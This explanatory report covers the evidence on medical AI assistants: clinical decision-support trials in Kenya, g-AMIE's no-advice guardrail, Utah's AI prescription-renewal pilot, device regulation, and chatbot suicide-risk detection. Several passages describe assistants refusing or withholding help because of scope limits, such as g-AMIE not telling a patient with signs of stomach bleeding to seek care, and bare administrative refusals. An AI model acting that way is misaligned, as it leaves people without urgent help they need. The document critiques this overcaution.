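OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The random allocation and blinded ratings limit how much these ties could have biased the result. A harder problem is that some of the apparent improvement may be better documentation of the same care, because the doctors rated notes rather than care and the tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes. The raters also agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error.

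Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. In both of those cases the model detected the danger, and the failure came afterwards. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the group without the tool. The model raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs, but the software hid them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. The model raised red alerts that recommended oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups were unreliable in those first weeks and Penda wasn't yet recording acknowledgements.

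### The randomised trial

A largely different team then ran a formal trial at Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025, with funding from the Gates Foundation. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the trial. Three of the paper's 15 authors worked for Penda and none worked for OpenAI, which had given Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the study. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, a missed diagnosis, unplanned emergency care and death.

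Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports the 23% as a decrease in failures, although the raw count was slightly higher with the tool. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

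The tool did improve the records. Independent Kenyan doctors were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had used it. But the trial provides little evidence about missed emergencies, because it excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral when they arrived. Patients with a hidden emergency could still have taken part, but probably too few did to measure.

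### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after too many false or unimportant ones. AI Consult gave its users about seven or eight responses per visit, most of which didn't interrupt them. Njeri's team sees five or six patients an hour, so if 45% of visits start with a red response, a clinician at that pace gets a pop-up in two or three visits an hour. Few of those can be emergencies. An infant short of oxygen triggers the same red alert as a missing temperature, and a separate colour for life-threatening problems might help clinicians notice them.

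Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved. At first the rate was between 35% and 40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Slow software partly explains why showing them made almost no difference. Penda then sped up the tool, coached clinicians, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The fall in errors was also larger after this effort began.

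The trial added no such incentives. Its panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases. Showing good advice in a pop-up that nobody could skip evidently did not ensure that clinicians followed it.

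Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,469 visits in which clinicians used the older, on-request version. Reviewers judged 115 of the model's responses potentially harmful. Clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

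This gap may reflect clinicians' reluctance to change course as much as misplaced trust in the tool. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can follow that kind of advice by carrying on, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan. The patient is no safer under either explanation, and a clinician whose mistake has been endorsed has less reason to recheck it.

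AI Consult's green tick carries the same risk. In the 39,849-visit study, doctors found a diagnostic error in 21% of the rated visits where the model's last response on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 34% of those where its last response on treatment was green. Red visits had far more errors, so the colours are informative, but a clinician who takes green to mean the plan is correct will often be wrong.

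### Unstaffed hours and review capacity

A review queue or live transfer also depends on someone being at work. A nurse who works from nine to five on weekdays covers 40 of the week's 168 hours, so a case that arrives just after five on Friday waits 64 hours.

Even with round-the-clock staffing, patients can wait hours if flags arrive faster than a nurse can handle them. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 conversations, the assistant flagged 108,500. Spread evenly over a year, that is about 12 an hour, and a nurse who needs three minutes for each can handle 20 an hour. But suppose 36 arrive each hour for three hours one evening. By the end, 48 patients are waiting, and the last of them will wait nearly two and a half hours. At the precision in that example, about four of the 48 have an emergency.

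Sorting the queue by urgency helps only if the ratings are right, and the nurse would have to read less carefully to work faster. A service can instead set a maximum wait for each level of urgency and have the software track how long each patient has waited. When the queue is too long or the nurse has gone home, the assistant should tell the patient where to get help now instead of promising a review.

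## Scope boundaries: what a system may not do, and how that is enforced

A scope boundary keeps a system from doing work it shouldn't do at all, whereas escalation deals with cases the system has recognised as urgent. Designers limit which patients a system may be used for, which problems it may address and which actions it may take.

Limits on patients exclude people for whom the system's rules don't hold. A pulse of 140 is normal in a newborn but alarming in a resting adult, and a bad headache late in pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia. Limits on problems exclude areas of medicine such as mental health, or everything except one disease, as with eye-screening software. Limits on actions apply even when the patient and problem are within scope. A service might let its assistant ask about symptoms but not name a diagnosis, or renew a prescription but not start one.

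### Disclaimers and enforced limits

Many apps have a disclaimer in their terms of service that they do not provide medical advice. The disclaimer doesn't change how the software behaves, so the man with "heartburn" can still ask what is wrong with him and get an answer. It protects him only if he reads it, believes it over the app's confident reply, and has someone else to ask.

Designers can enforce a limit with an eligibility check, which asks for facts such as age and pregnancy and turns away anyone the system doesn't serve. The check depends on correct answers, and a woman who is five weeks pregnant may not know she is. Designers can also block an action outright. If the ordering software accepts only drugs on an approved list, and morphine isn't on it, a patient who talks the language model into ordering morphine still won't get any.

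Designers can block a system from placing orders or making bookings, but they can't limit what it writes in the same way, because a model that can ask about chest pain can also write "this sounds like reflux". Instead, they use a guardrail, a separate check that can block or rewrite the model's output before anyone sees it.

### How g-AMIE takes a history without giving advice

Google's AMIE interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a version called g-AMIE that may do only the first of these with the patient. It must not give individualised medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis, or a recommendation such as a treatment, test or referral, tailored to the person in the conversation. A physician gives that advice later. The process has six steps:

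1. A dialogue agent, which is a language model with instructions for one task, asks about the main complaint and the patient's medical, family and social history. Before each reply it updates a summary of what it has learned and uses this to decide whether to keep asking.
2. In its second phase, the agent drafts a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient doesn't see, and asks questions that would help tell them apart.
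3. In its third phase, it reads its summary back, asks the patient to correct it, invites questions, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.
4. In all three phases, a guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individualised advice, the guardrail agent rewrites it, with at most three attempts.
5. After the conversation, another component writes a structured note in four parts, covering what the patient reported, any measurements or test results, the likely diagnoses, and a plan. It writes the two factual parts first and bases the others on them. It then drafts a message to the patient.
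6. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits whatever needs changing, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The dialogue agent's instructions already forbid it from giving advice. But worried patients press for a diagnosis, and a model tuned to be helpful may give them one, so Vedadi and colleagues added the guardrail.

The guardrail can only be as precise as the definition it enforces. Three medical students labelled 1,309 replies from 100 earlier AMIE conversations and agreed on 80% of them. The researchers built their answer key from the two students who agreed most often, and the model behind the guardrail matched that key about 96% of the time. At 13 replies per conversation, this is roughly one mistake every two conversations, although some of those mistakes would be rewrites of harmless replies.

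### The 60-scenario simulation

The researchers tested this arrangement on 60 scripted cases. For each case, an actor played the patient in three text conversations, one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career primary care physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three had to take a history without giving advice, then write the note and the message. More experienced physicians reviewed the results without knowing who had taken the history, and independent physicians rated the outcome.

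| Share of scenarios | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept within the limit | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Definitely gave individualised advice | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewing physician sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

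g-AMIE stayed within the limit about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and produced better diagnoses than either group. Its questions covered 64% of the red flags on the scenarios' checklists, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians.

Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking of AI and clinicians. Physicians normally explain their thinking as they go, and the participants had not been trained to withhold it or to consult by text. Only one rater judged whether each conversation stayed within the limit, and that limit was often unclear. In one conversation, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of their blood pressure would be helpful, which is arguably a recommendation. A Gemini model scored the diagnoses, and g-AMIE also runs on Gemini. All the researchers work for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

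The physician's review makes a licensed person responsible for the advice, but in this test it did not reliably improve the advice. Edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. Independent raters thought the reviewing physician had made the right decision about the message in half of the scenarios, and in most of the others they thought the message needed different edits.

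Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text in an earlier AMIE study, though differences between the two studies may explain some of the saving. Physicians also said that editing the notes was mentally demanding, often because they felt they had to write for several audiences, such as the patient and other clinicians.

### Utah's limits on an AI that renews prescriptions

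Since January 2026, the health chatbot company Doctronic has been testing a limit on what its AI may do, using real patients. Utah allows the AI to renew prescriptions, normally a job for a licensed clinician. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title.

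The AI may renew 192 listed drugs for Utah residents, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, if a licensed provider has already prescribed them. The list includes drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as blood thinners and nitroglycerin, which treats chest pain from heart disease. The AI may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

Several checks enforce these limits. An outside company verifies the patient's identity, and the patient photographs the pill bottle or its label so that the software can match the name and dose. The software then looks for a newer prescription in a national pharmacy database, and if it finds one with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician. After these checks, the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent changes in health, blood tests and symptoms. It must also send a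 physician any case with conflicting answers, unusual complexity or signs of a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician's review.

Physicians' involvement shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, they review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review a sample of 5–10% each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the 250 and 1,000 counts as applying to each group of medicines separately, which would keep physicians closely involved for much longer.

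About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said no one had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit, but "hard stops" prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

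Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget reports that the AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician.

An agreement rate of 91% is reassuring while a physician checks every renewal first. It would be less reassuring in the third phase, when physicians would review only 5–10% of renewals, after the orders had gone to the pharmacy. If physicians would still object to 9% of renewals, the sample would include only about five to nine of the 90 such cases in every 1,000. Many of the objections may be minor. Doctronic's own analyses, which the state's status page summarises for about the first three months, rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk".

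Later figures are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic, citing an investigation published by the Utah broadcaster KUER, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Some of the other requests may have gone to a physician, while some patients may have failed a check or given up, and these outcomes have very different implications for safety. In 13 renewals, two reviewing physicians both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state.

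### Criticisms of the Utah trial

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in an April letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the letter strongly recommended suspending the trial. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

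A more basic criticism is that the AI may not have access to patients' medical records. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic quotes Jaiswal and colleagues, who point out in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public documents don't show that the system can read a patient's results or a doctor's notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. The agreement requires the AI to ask whether the patient has had the right tests, but a patient can truthfully say yes without knowing that a result was abnormal. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the state's AI office examined whether to require access to health records.

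The evidence in Doctronic's proposal was also a poor match for the task. The company compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent care consultations, and the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Renewing a drug safely depends more on noticing what has changed since a doctor last saw the patient. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the legal scholar Michelle Mello thinks the trial deserves a fair hearing but is concerned that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm. The agreement itself preserves patients' right to sue.

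*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October, Utah's pilots also included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI.

### How intended purpose makes software a medical device

US states regulate the practice of medicine, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. ABC News reports that Doctronic's executives regard their AI as practising medicine, and that they would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think the product falls under the FDA's authority. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

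Whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. Under US law, a product is a device if it is intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Regulators infer the maker's intention mainly from labels, instructions and advertising, though the FDA can also consider the product's design and how the company sells it. The same language model can therefore be part of a medical device in one company's product but not in another's.

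A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

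Software that reads retinal photographs fails the first condition, and an assistant that advises patients fails the third. A tool that checks a doctor's notes could meet all four. The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for time-critical decisions still has difficulty meeting the fourth condition, because a clinician in an emergency may have no time to check the reasoning. An emergency alert can therefore face stricter rules than advice on routine care.

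European Union law also starts from the purpose the maker states in its labels, instructions and promotional material. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an independent body, and the requirements rise with the harm a wrong decision could cause. Britain has kept older rules that place more software in the lowest risk class, where makers can largely certify their own products. Under the British regulator's guidance, a maker cannot avoid these rules by printing "not a medical device" on a product whose other claims imply a medical purpose.

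### Assistants that are "not for diagnosis or treatment"

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It also said physicians had helped shape how urgently the assistant encourages people to see a clinician. Advising someone to see a doctor today rather than next month is a triage decision, even if the reply never names a disease. The Pew survey found that many people use chatbots for such advice.

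An assistant that reads a man's age, symptoms and medical records and then tells him he can wait has applied a list of warning signs for him. A company can reasonably argue that medical books and search engines also help people decide whether to wait, and that nobody regulates them as devices. But a book gives every reader the same list and leaves them to decide whether it applies. If the assistant is wrong, the man may have less reason to keep worrying than he would after reading a book.

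How the law should classify such products remains disputed. For safety testing, how people use a product matters more than its stated purpose. If many people ask an assistant whether they can stay at home, its maker should measure how often it wrongly says yes, regardless of its terms of service.

### When a limit conflicts with an emergency

One g-AMIE conversation shows how a limit can get in the way of safe advice. An actor played Amy, a 47-year-old woman with a burning pain in her stomach. Near the end, she mentioned vomiting twice the previous week and said the vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a classic sign of bleeding in the stomach or nearby. g-AMIE replied that this could be a sign of something significant and added it to her information. When she asked whether she might have cancer, it said that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities and that she would receive instructions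 by email. The conversation ended without any advice on what to do if she vomited again.

The reviewing physician later added that warning to the message, telling her to go to hospital if the vomiting returned before anyone had seen her. By the study's measure, g-AMIE had done well to give no advice, but in real life she might have started bleeding again before the message arrived.

"Go to hospital now" is a recommendation tailored to one person's symptoms, so it counts as individualised medical advice under the definition. If the dialogue agent wrote that sentence, a guardrail applying the definition literally would remove it. Designers therefore need to write the exception for emergencies into both the guardrail and the dialogue agent's instructions.

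A precedence rule settles the conflict by stating which instruction wins:

1. The system looks for red flags in every message, before it checks identity, eligibility or topic.
2. If it finds one that suggests an emergency, it tells the patient to get emergency help. No scope limit applies to that instruction.
3. Otherwise it applies its scope limits. If it declines a request, it says who can help and which symptoms would need an ambulance.

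The emergency exception could give the model a way around its limits, since a patient could mention chest pain to get a diagnosis. Designers can prevent this by exempting only fixed messages that people wrote in advance. Physicians can approve those messages and the red flags that trigger them, which keeps a licensed person responsible for medical advice, as the limit was meant to do. Loop Health's assistant, Luna, already answers emergency keywords with a fixed message. Some laws now require chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which is a precedence rule for one kind of emergency.

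The order of the checks matters as much as the rule. Suppose the man already takes omeprazole for acid reflux, and asks a service like Doctronic's to renew it because his heartburn has been worse since he climbed the stairs. His request is within scope because omeprazole is on Utah's list and a doctor has prescribed it to him before. Under the agreement, the AI verifies his identity and prescription before it asks any medical questions, and it asks about symptoms last. Doctronic's monitoring software is supposed to detect high-risk situations as they arise, and might catch what he wrote. If it doesn't, he could be having a heart attack and still have to photograph his pill bottle before the AI asks about his symptoms.

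The agreement sends urgent cases to a physician but doesn't mention telling the patient to call an ambulance. Under Utah's telehealth law, providers should know about emergency services near the patient, but under the agreement the AI meets that duty if it follows the escalation protocols. A physician who responds within a minute could tell the patient to call 911. A fixed message would do so sooner, and would still work if no physician was free.

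Under a precedence rule, even a pharmacy's shopping assistant needs some way to detect red flags, and it will raise false alarms. Its maker may also fear that screening for emergencies will make the product look like a medical device. A fixed instruction to call an ambulance for chest pain is closer to a printed warning than to a diagnosis, but an assistant that asks follow-up questions and weighs the answers is harder to tell apart from a triage tool. Rules based on intended purpose could therefore discourage makers from adding the questions that would reveal the man's heart attack. Regulators could reduce that risk by stating that basic emergency screening does not by itself make a product a medical device.

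Without a precedence rule, the man is likely to get a bare refusal, which amounts to a missed emergency because he still doesn't know to call an ambulance. He may take the polite tone as a sign that nothing is seriously wrong. The refusal would pass a test that only checks whether the system stayed within its limits.

Refusals for administrative reasons can be dangerous too. Under the agreement, if Doctronic's software can't match a patient to the name on the bottle, it will politely explain that it can't help and give an email address for technical support. The drugs on the list include apixaban, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Stopping it suddenly raises their risk of a stroke. Patients who have run out need to know that they shouldn't miss doses, that a pharmacist may be able to help today, and that they should call 911 if their face droops or their speech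 is slurred.

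## Suicidal thoughts and self-harm as red flags

The man with "heartburn" wants to know what is wrong and has no reason to hide his symptoms, so a fixed message telling him to call an ambulance works well for him. Someone who is thinking about suicide may be much less willing to talk. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a background paper for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) explain that many people keep quiet because they fear being forced to stay in a psychiatric hospital. Others only hint, perhaps by saying they have become a burden or no longer feel close to anyone.

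The signs can also be spread over a long conversation. A student who wants help with an essay might mention that she is sleeping badly, then that she keeps skipping meals, and an hour later that she has stopped going to classes. None of these remarks indicates an emergency on its own, but together they should prompt a question.

If an assistant lectures a suicidal person or changes the subject, they may stop mentioning how they feel, and the system then has nothing to detect. By contrast, a man with chest pain who gets poor advice still has the pain, which may yet send him to hospital. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025) found that OLMo-2-32b, an open model, became less likely to invite the user to keep talking as signs of risk built up, which is the opposite of good clinical practice.

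### Grading the risk

Clinicians grade suicidal thoughts by how close they are to action. The most prominent scale, the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, has five levels of suicidal thoughts and covers suicidal behaviour separately. The last column of the table shows one reasonable way for a chatbot to respond at each level, and is not part of the scale.

| Level | What the person reports | A reasonable response |
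| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive thoughts | Wishing to be dead or not to wake up | Keep talking, ask directly about suicide, offer a crisis line and suggest seeing a doctor within a day or two |
| Active thoughts | Thinking about ending their life, with no method in mind | Also ask about method, intent and plan |
| Method | Having a method in mind, without intending to use it | Also urge same-day contact with a professional, and distance from the means |
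| Intent | Some intention to act, without a worked-out plan | Urge them to contact a crisis line or emergency services now and not to stay alone |
| Plan | A plan and the intention to carry it out | Tell them to call emergency services now, and help them reach someone who can stay with them |

Some people harm themselves to relieve emotional pain, with no wish to die. These five levels don't cover them, but self-harm raises the risk of a later suicide attempt, so a system should ask them about suicidal thoughts too. Past attempts and past self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide, but a chatbot usually has no record of either.

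Even with a full history, clinicians can't predict suicide well. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Clinicians often underestimate risk too. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. A system can therefore use a risk grade to decide how urgently to respond, but it should never treat a low grade as proof that someone is safe.

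### Classifiers, banners and human reviewers

Most large chatbots use both the main model and a classifier to notice a crisis. The classifier is a smaller AI model that reads the conversation and flags signs of suicide or self-harm. A flag can trigger a banner with a crisis line, a safer reply, or a review by a person. Because the classifier and the main model work separately, a user may get a caring reply without a banner or a poor reply with one.

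Anthropic has published the protocol for its assistant, Claude. A classifier flags messages from users who may be at risk, as well as fiction about suicide and messages from people worried about someone else. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the company would rather offer support that nobody needs than miss someone who needs it. When the classifier flags a message, a banner offers helplines for the user's region. Users can also spend about five minutes making a safety plan with the non-profit Koko. The plan lists their warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer.

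Once the banner has appeared, it does not appear again for about two hours. This spares users a repeated message, but someone can move from passive thoughts to a plan in that time, and then only Claude's reply can direct them to help. Hospitals that mute repeated sepsis alerts run the same risk.

OpenAI also involves people the user knows. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult as a trusted contact, who must accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. Trained reviewers then assess the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without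 any of the chat. Parents can receive similar alerts about a teenager's linked account. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) adds that OpenAI now tests its models on long simulated conversations about mental health.

Companies differ on whether a chatbot should keep talking with a user in crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz compared public policies in February 2026 and found that Google's Gemini was meant to redirect users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. They warn that cutting someone off in a crisis can do harm.

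### What triggered the banner in ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) checked how reliably one such banner appeared. As part of a wider triage study, they wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, with and without laboratory results and vital signs. They sent each version to ChatGPT Health 16 times in January 2026, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care. The table shows how many of the 16 runs triggered the banner.

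| Scenario | Thoughts, as the study classed them | With laboratory data | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal thoughts with a method | Active, with a method | 0 | 16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent | Active, with a method | 0 | 0 |
| First suicidal thoughts, under acute stress | Active, with a method | 0 | 0 |
| After losing a job | Active, no method | 0 | 0 |
| After antidepressants failed | Active, no method | 16 | 7 |
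| Linked to alcohol | Active, no method | 0 | 0 |
| Worsening depression | Passive | 2 | 0 |

The banner appeared in 41 of 224 runs. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher, describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts support only the weaker claim that the banner appeared less often in runs with a method (16 of 96) than in runs with active thoughts but no method (23 of 96). In each group, every appearance came from a single scenario.

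The study also labels the antidepressant scenario inconsistently, which adds to the doubt. The scenario's title describes the thoughts as passive, but the results table classes them as active. If they are counted as passive, the banner appeared in 25 of 64 runs with passive thoughts (39%) and 16 of 160 with active ones (10%). The inversion then looks much stronger, but it still depends on one scenario.

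The results suggest that the trigger responded to something other than danger, perhaps the wording or how much of the message was about suicide. A classifier might classify a message full of blood results as a question about them, but laboratory data doesn't always suppress the banner. Adding it to the antidepressant scenario raised the banner's appearances from seven to 16. The test can't show what the classifier was reacting to. The 16 runs of each version used almost the same text, so they are more like one test repeated than 16 separate patients.

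Patients could still get useful advice when the banner was missing. The study's totals imply that in the scenario where the banner vanished, at least 30 of the 32 replies recommended seeing a doctor within 48 hours or going to an emergency department. But the crisis banner was missing in 80 of 96 runs with an identified method, so it was not a dependable safeguard in January 2026. OpenAI may have changed the trigger since then.

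### Testing whole conversations

Each of those scenarios came in a single message. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had language models play users at different levels of risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, giving 270 ratings per aspect.

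Raters faulted a chatbot for failing to notice signs of risk in only four ratings. But in 144 (53%), they judged it potentially very harmful that the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger. In another 41 (15%), they found that it had not named a specific crisis service open around the clock. A chatbot that notices distress but doesn't ask about suicide can't tell passive thoughts from a plan, so it can't match its response to the level of risk.

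The clinicians found the simulated users' way of communicating only somewhat realistic. They all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that employs the study's lead researchers. They sometimes disagreed sharply, with one rating a reply as best practice and another as potentially very harmful. The chatbots they rated are no longer the newest.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested whether chatbots recommend help soon enough. They wrote eight sequences of five messages that move from vague distress to acute danger. For each sequence, experts chose the message by which a chatbot should have recommended suitable help. The team entered the messages into ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao in July and August 2026, and raters trained in mental health judged the replies.

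In ordinary conversation, the chatbots recommended suitable help in time in 12 of 24 cases. The researchers then started a new chat for each message, pasted in everything the user had said so far, and told the model to consider all of it. This raised the total to 21 of 24. Doubao accounted for most of the gain, while ChatGPT did slightly worse this way. Either the fresh start or the explicit instruction could explain the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that a system could keep a running record of what the user discloses and reassess the risk whenever something new appears.

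That might also cause more false alarms. In four other sequences about people who were very distressed but not suicidal, the chatbots wrongly identified suicide risk in 18% of replies in ordinary conversation and 22% with the pasted history, though the difference could be due to chance.

Peart and colleagues studied subtler signs, such as poor sleep and withdrawal from friends. They worked with three mental health support workers to write five remarks for each of nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In a chat about everyday tasks, they put either all five remarks in one message or one remark in every fifth message. GPT-5.5's reply met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the remarks came together, but in only 3% when they were spread out. The rates for Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick dropped similarly, while Claude Opus 5's fell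 only from 97% to 87%.

The standard was demanding, and a language model graded the replies. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of conversations even when the remarks were spread out. The researchers also tested the models without the classifiers and other safeguards that companies add to their apps. But the support workers almost never expected a weaker response to the spread-out remarks, so by their standard, most of these models missed people whom a human helper would have noticed.

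It is harder to establish exactly when a chatbot should have acted. *DistressBench* (2026), another test of crisis support, asked clinicians to label each turn of its conversations, and they agreed barely more often than chance. Liu and colleagues took their deadlines from experts who had discussed their disagreements, and a different panel might have set different ones.

### Laws that require a suicide protocol

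California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing social conversation. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, and publish their protocol. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to make reasonable efforts to detect these expressions and refer users to help.

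Other states followed, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, counted 11 states with chatbot laws by June 2026 and a twelfth law awaiting the governor's signature in Hawaii. All 12 laws require operators to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help, according to Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers*, and several also cover dangers such as eating disorders or violence to others. Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm or describing how to do it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

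Peart and colleagues object that the California and New York laws apply only when someone expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which leaves out the student with the essay. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) reports that Washington and Oregon also require companies to report the number of referrals each year. But that number doesn't include the people the system missed, and a company could raise it by showing the banner to more people who don't need it.

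### Contacting families or emergency services without consent

Clinicians can break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger. Saltz and Leibowicz treat it as an open question whether AI companies should do the same. The argument in favour is that the company may be the only one that knows about the danger, and a helpline number helps only if the person in crisis uses it.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might report threats against other people to the police but was not reporting self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support.

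Emergency visits can do harm. Saltz and Leibowicz report that these visits can be especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because a call could lead to a forced hospital stay. If users learned that a chatbot might send the police, some would stop confiding in it. In the threshold rule, those lost disclosures belong in C_over, the harm from a needless escalation, but they are very hard to count.

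A company also knows less than a clinician, and may not know where the user is or whether the message is part of a story. Human review would also require a large staff. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week tell ChatGPT about a suicide plan or intent. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each person, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time staff.

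Trusted Contact avoids much of this dispute because users agree to it in advance, ideally when they are well. But the most isolated people may have no one to nominate, and an hour is a long time for someone about to act. Alerts to parents raise a different problem because a teenager's distress may come from home.

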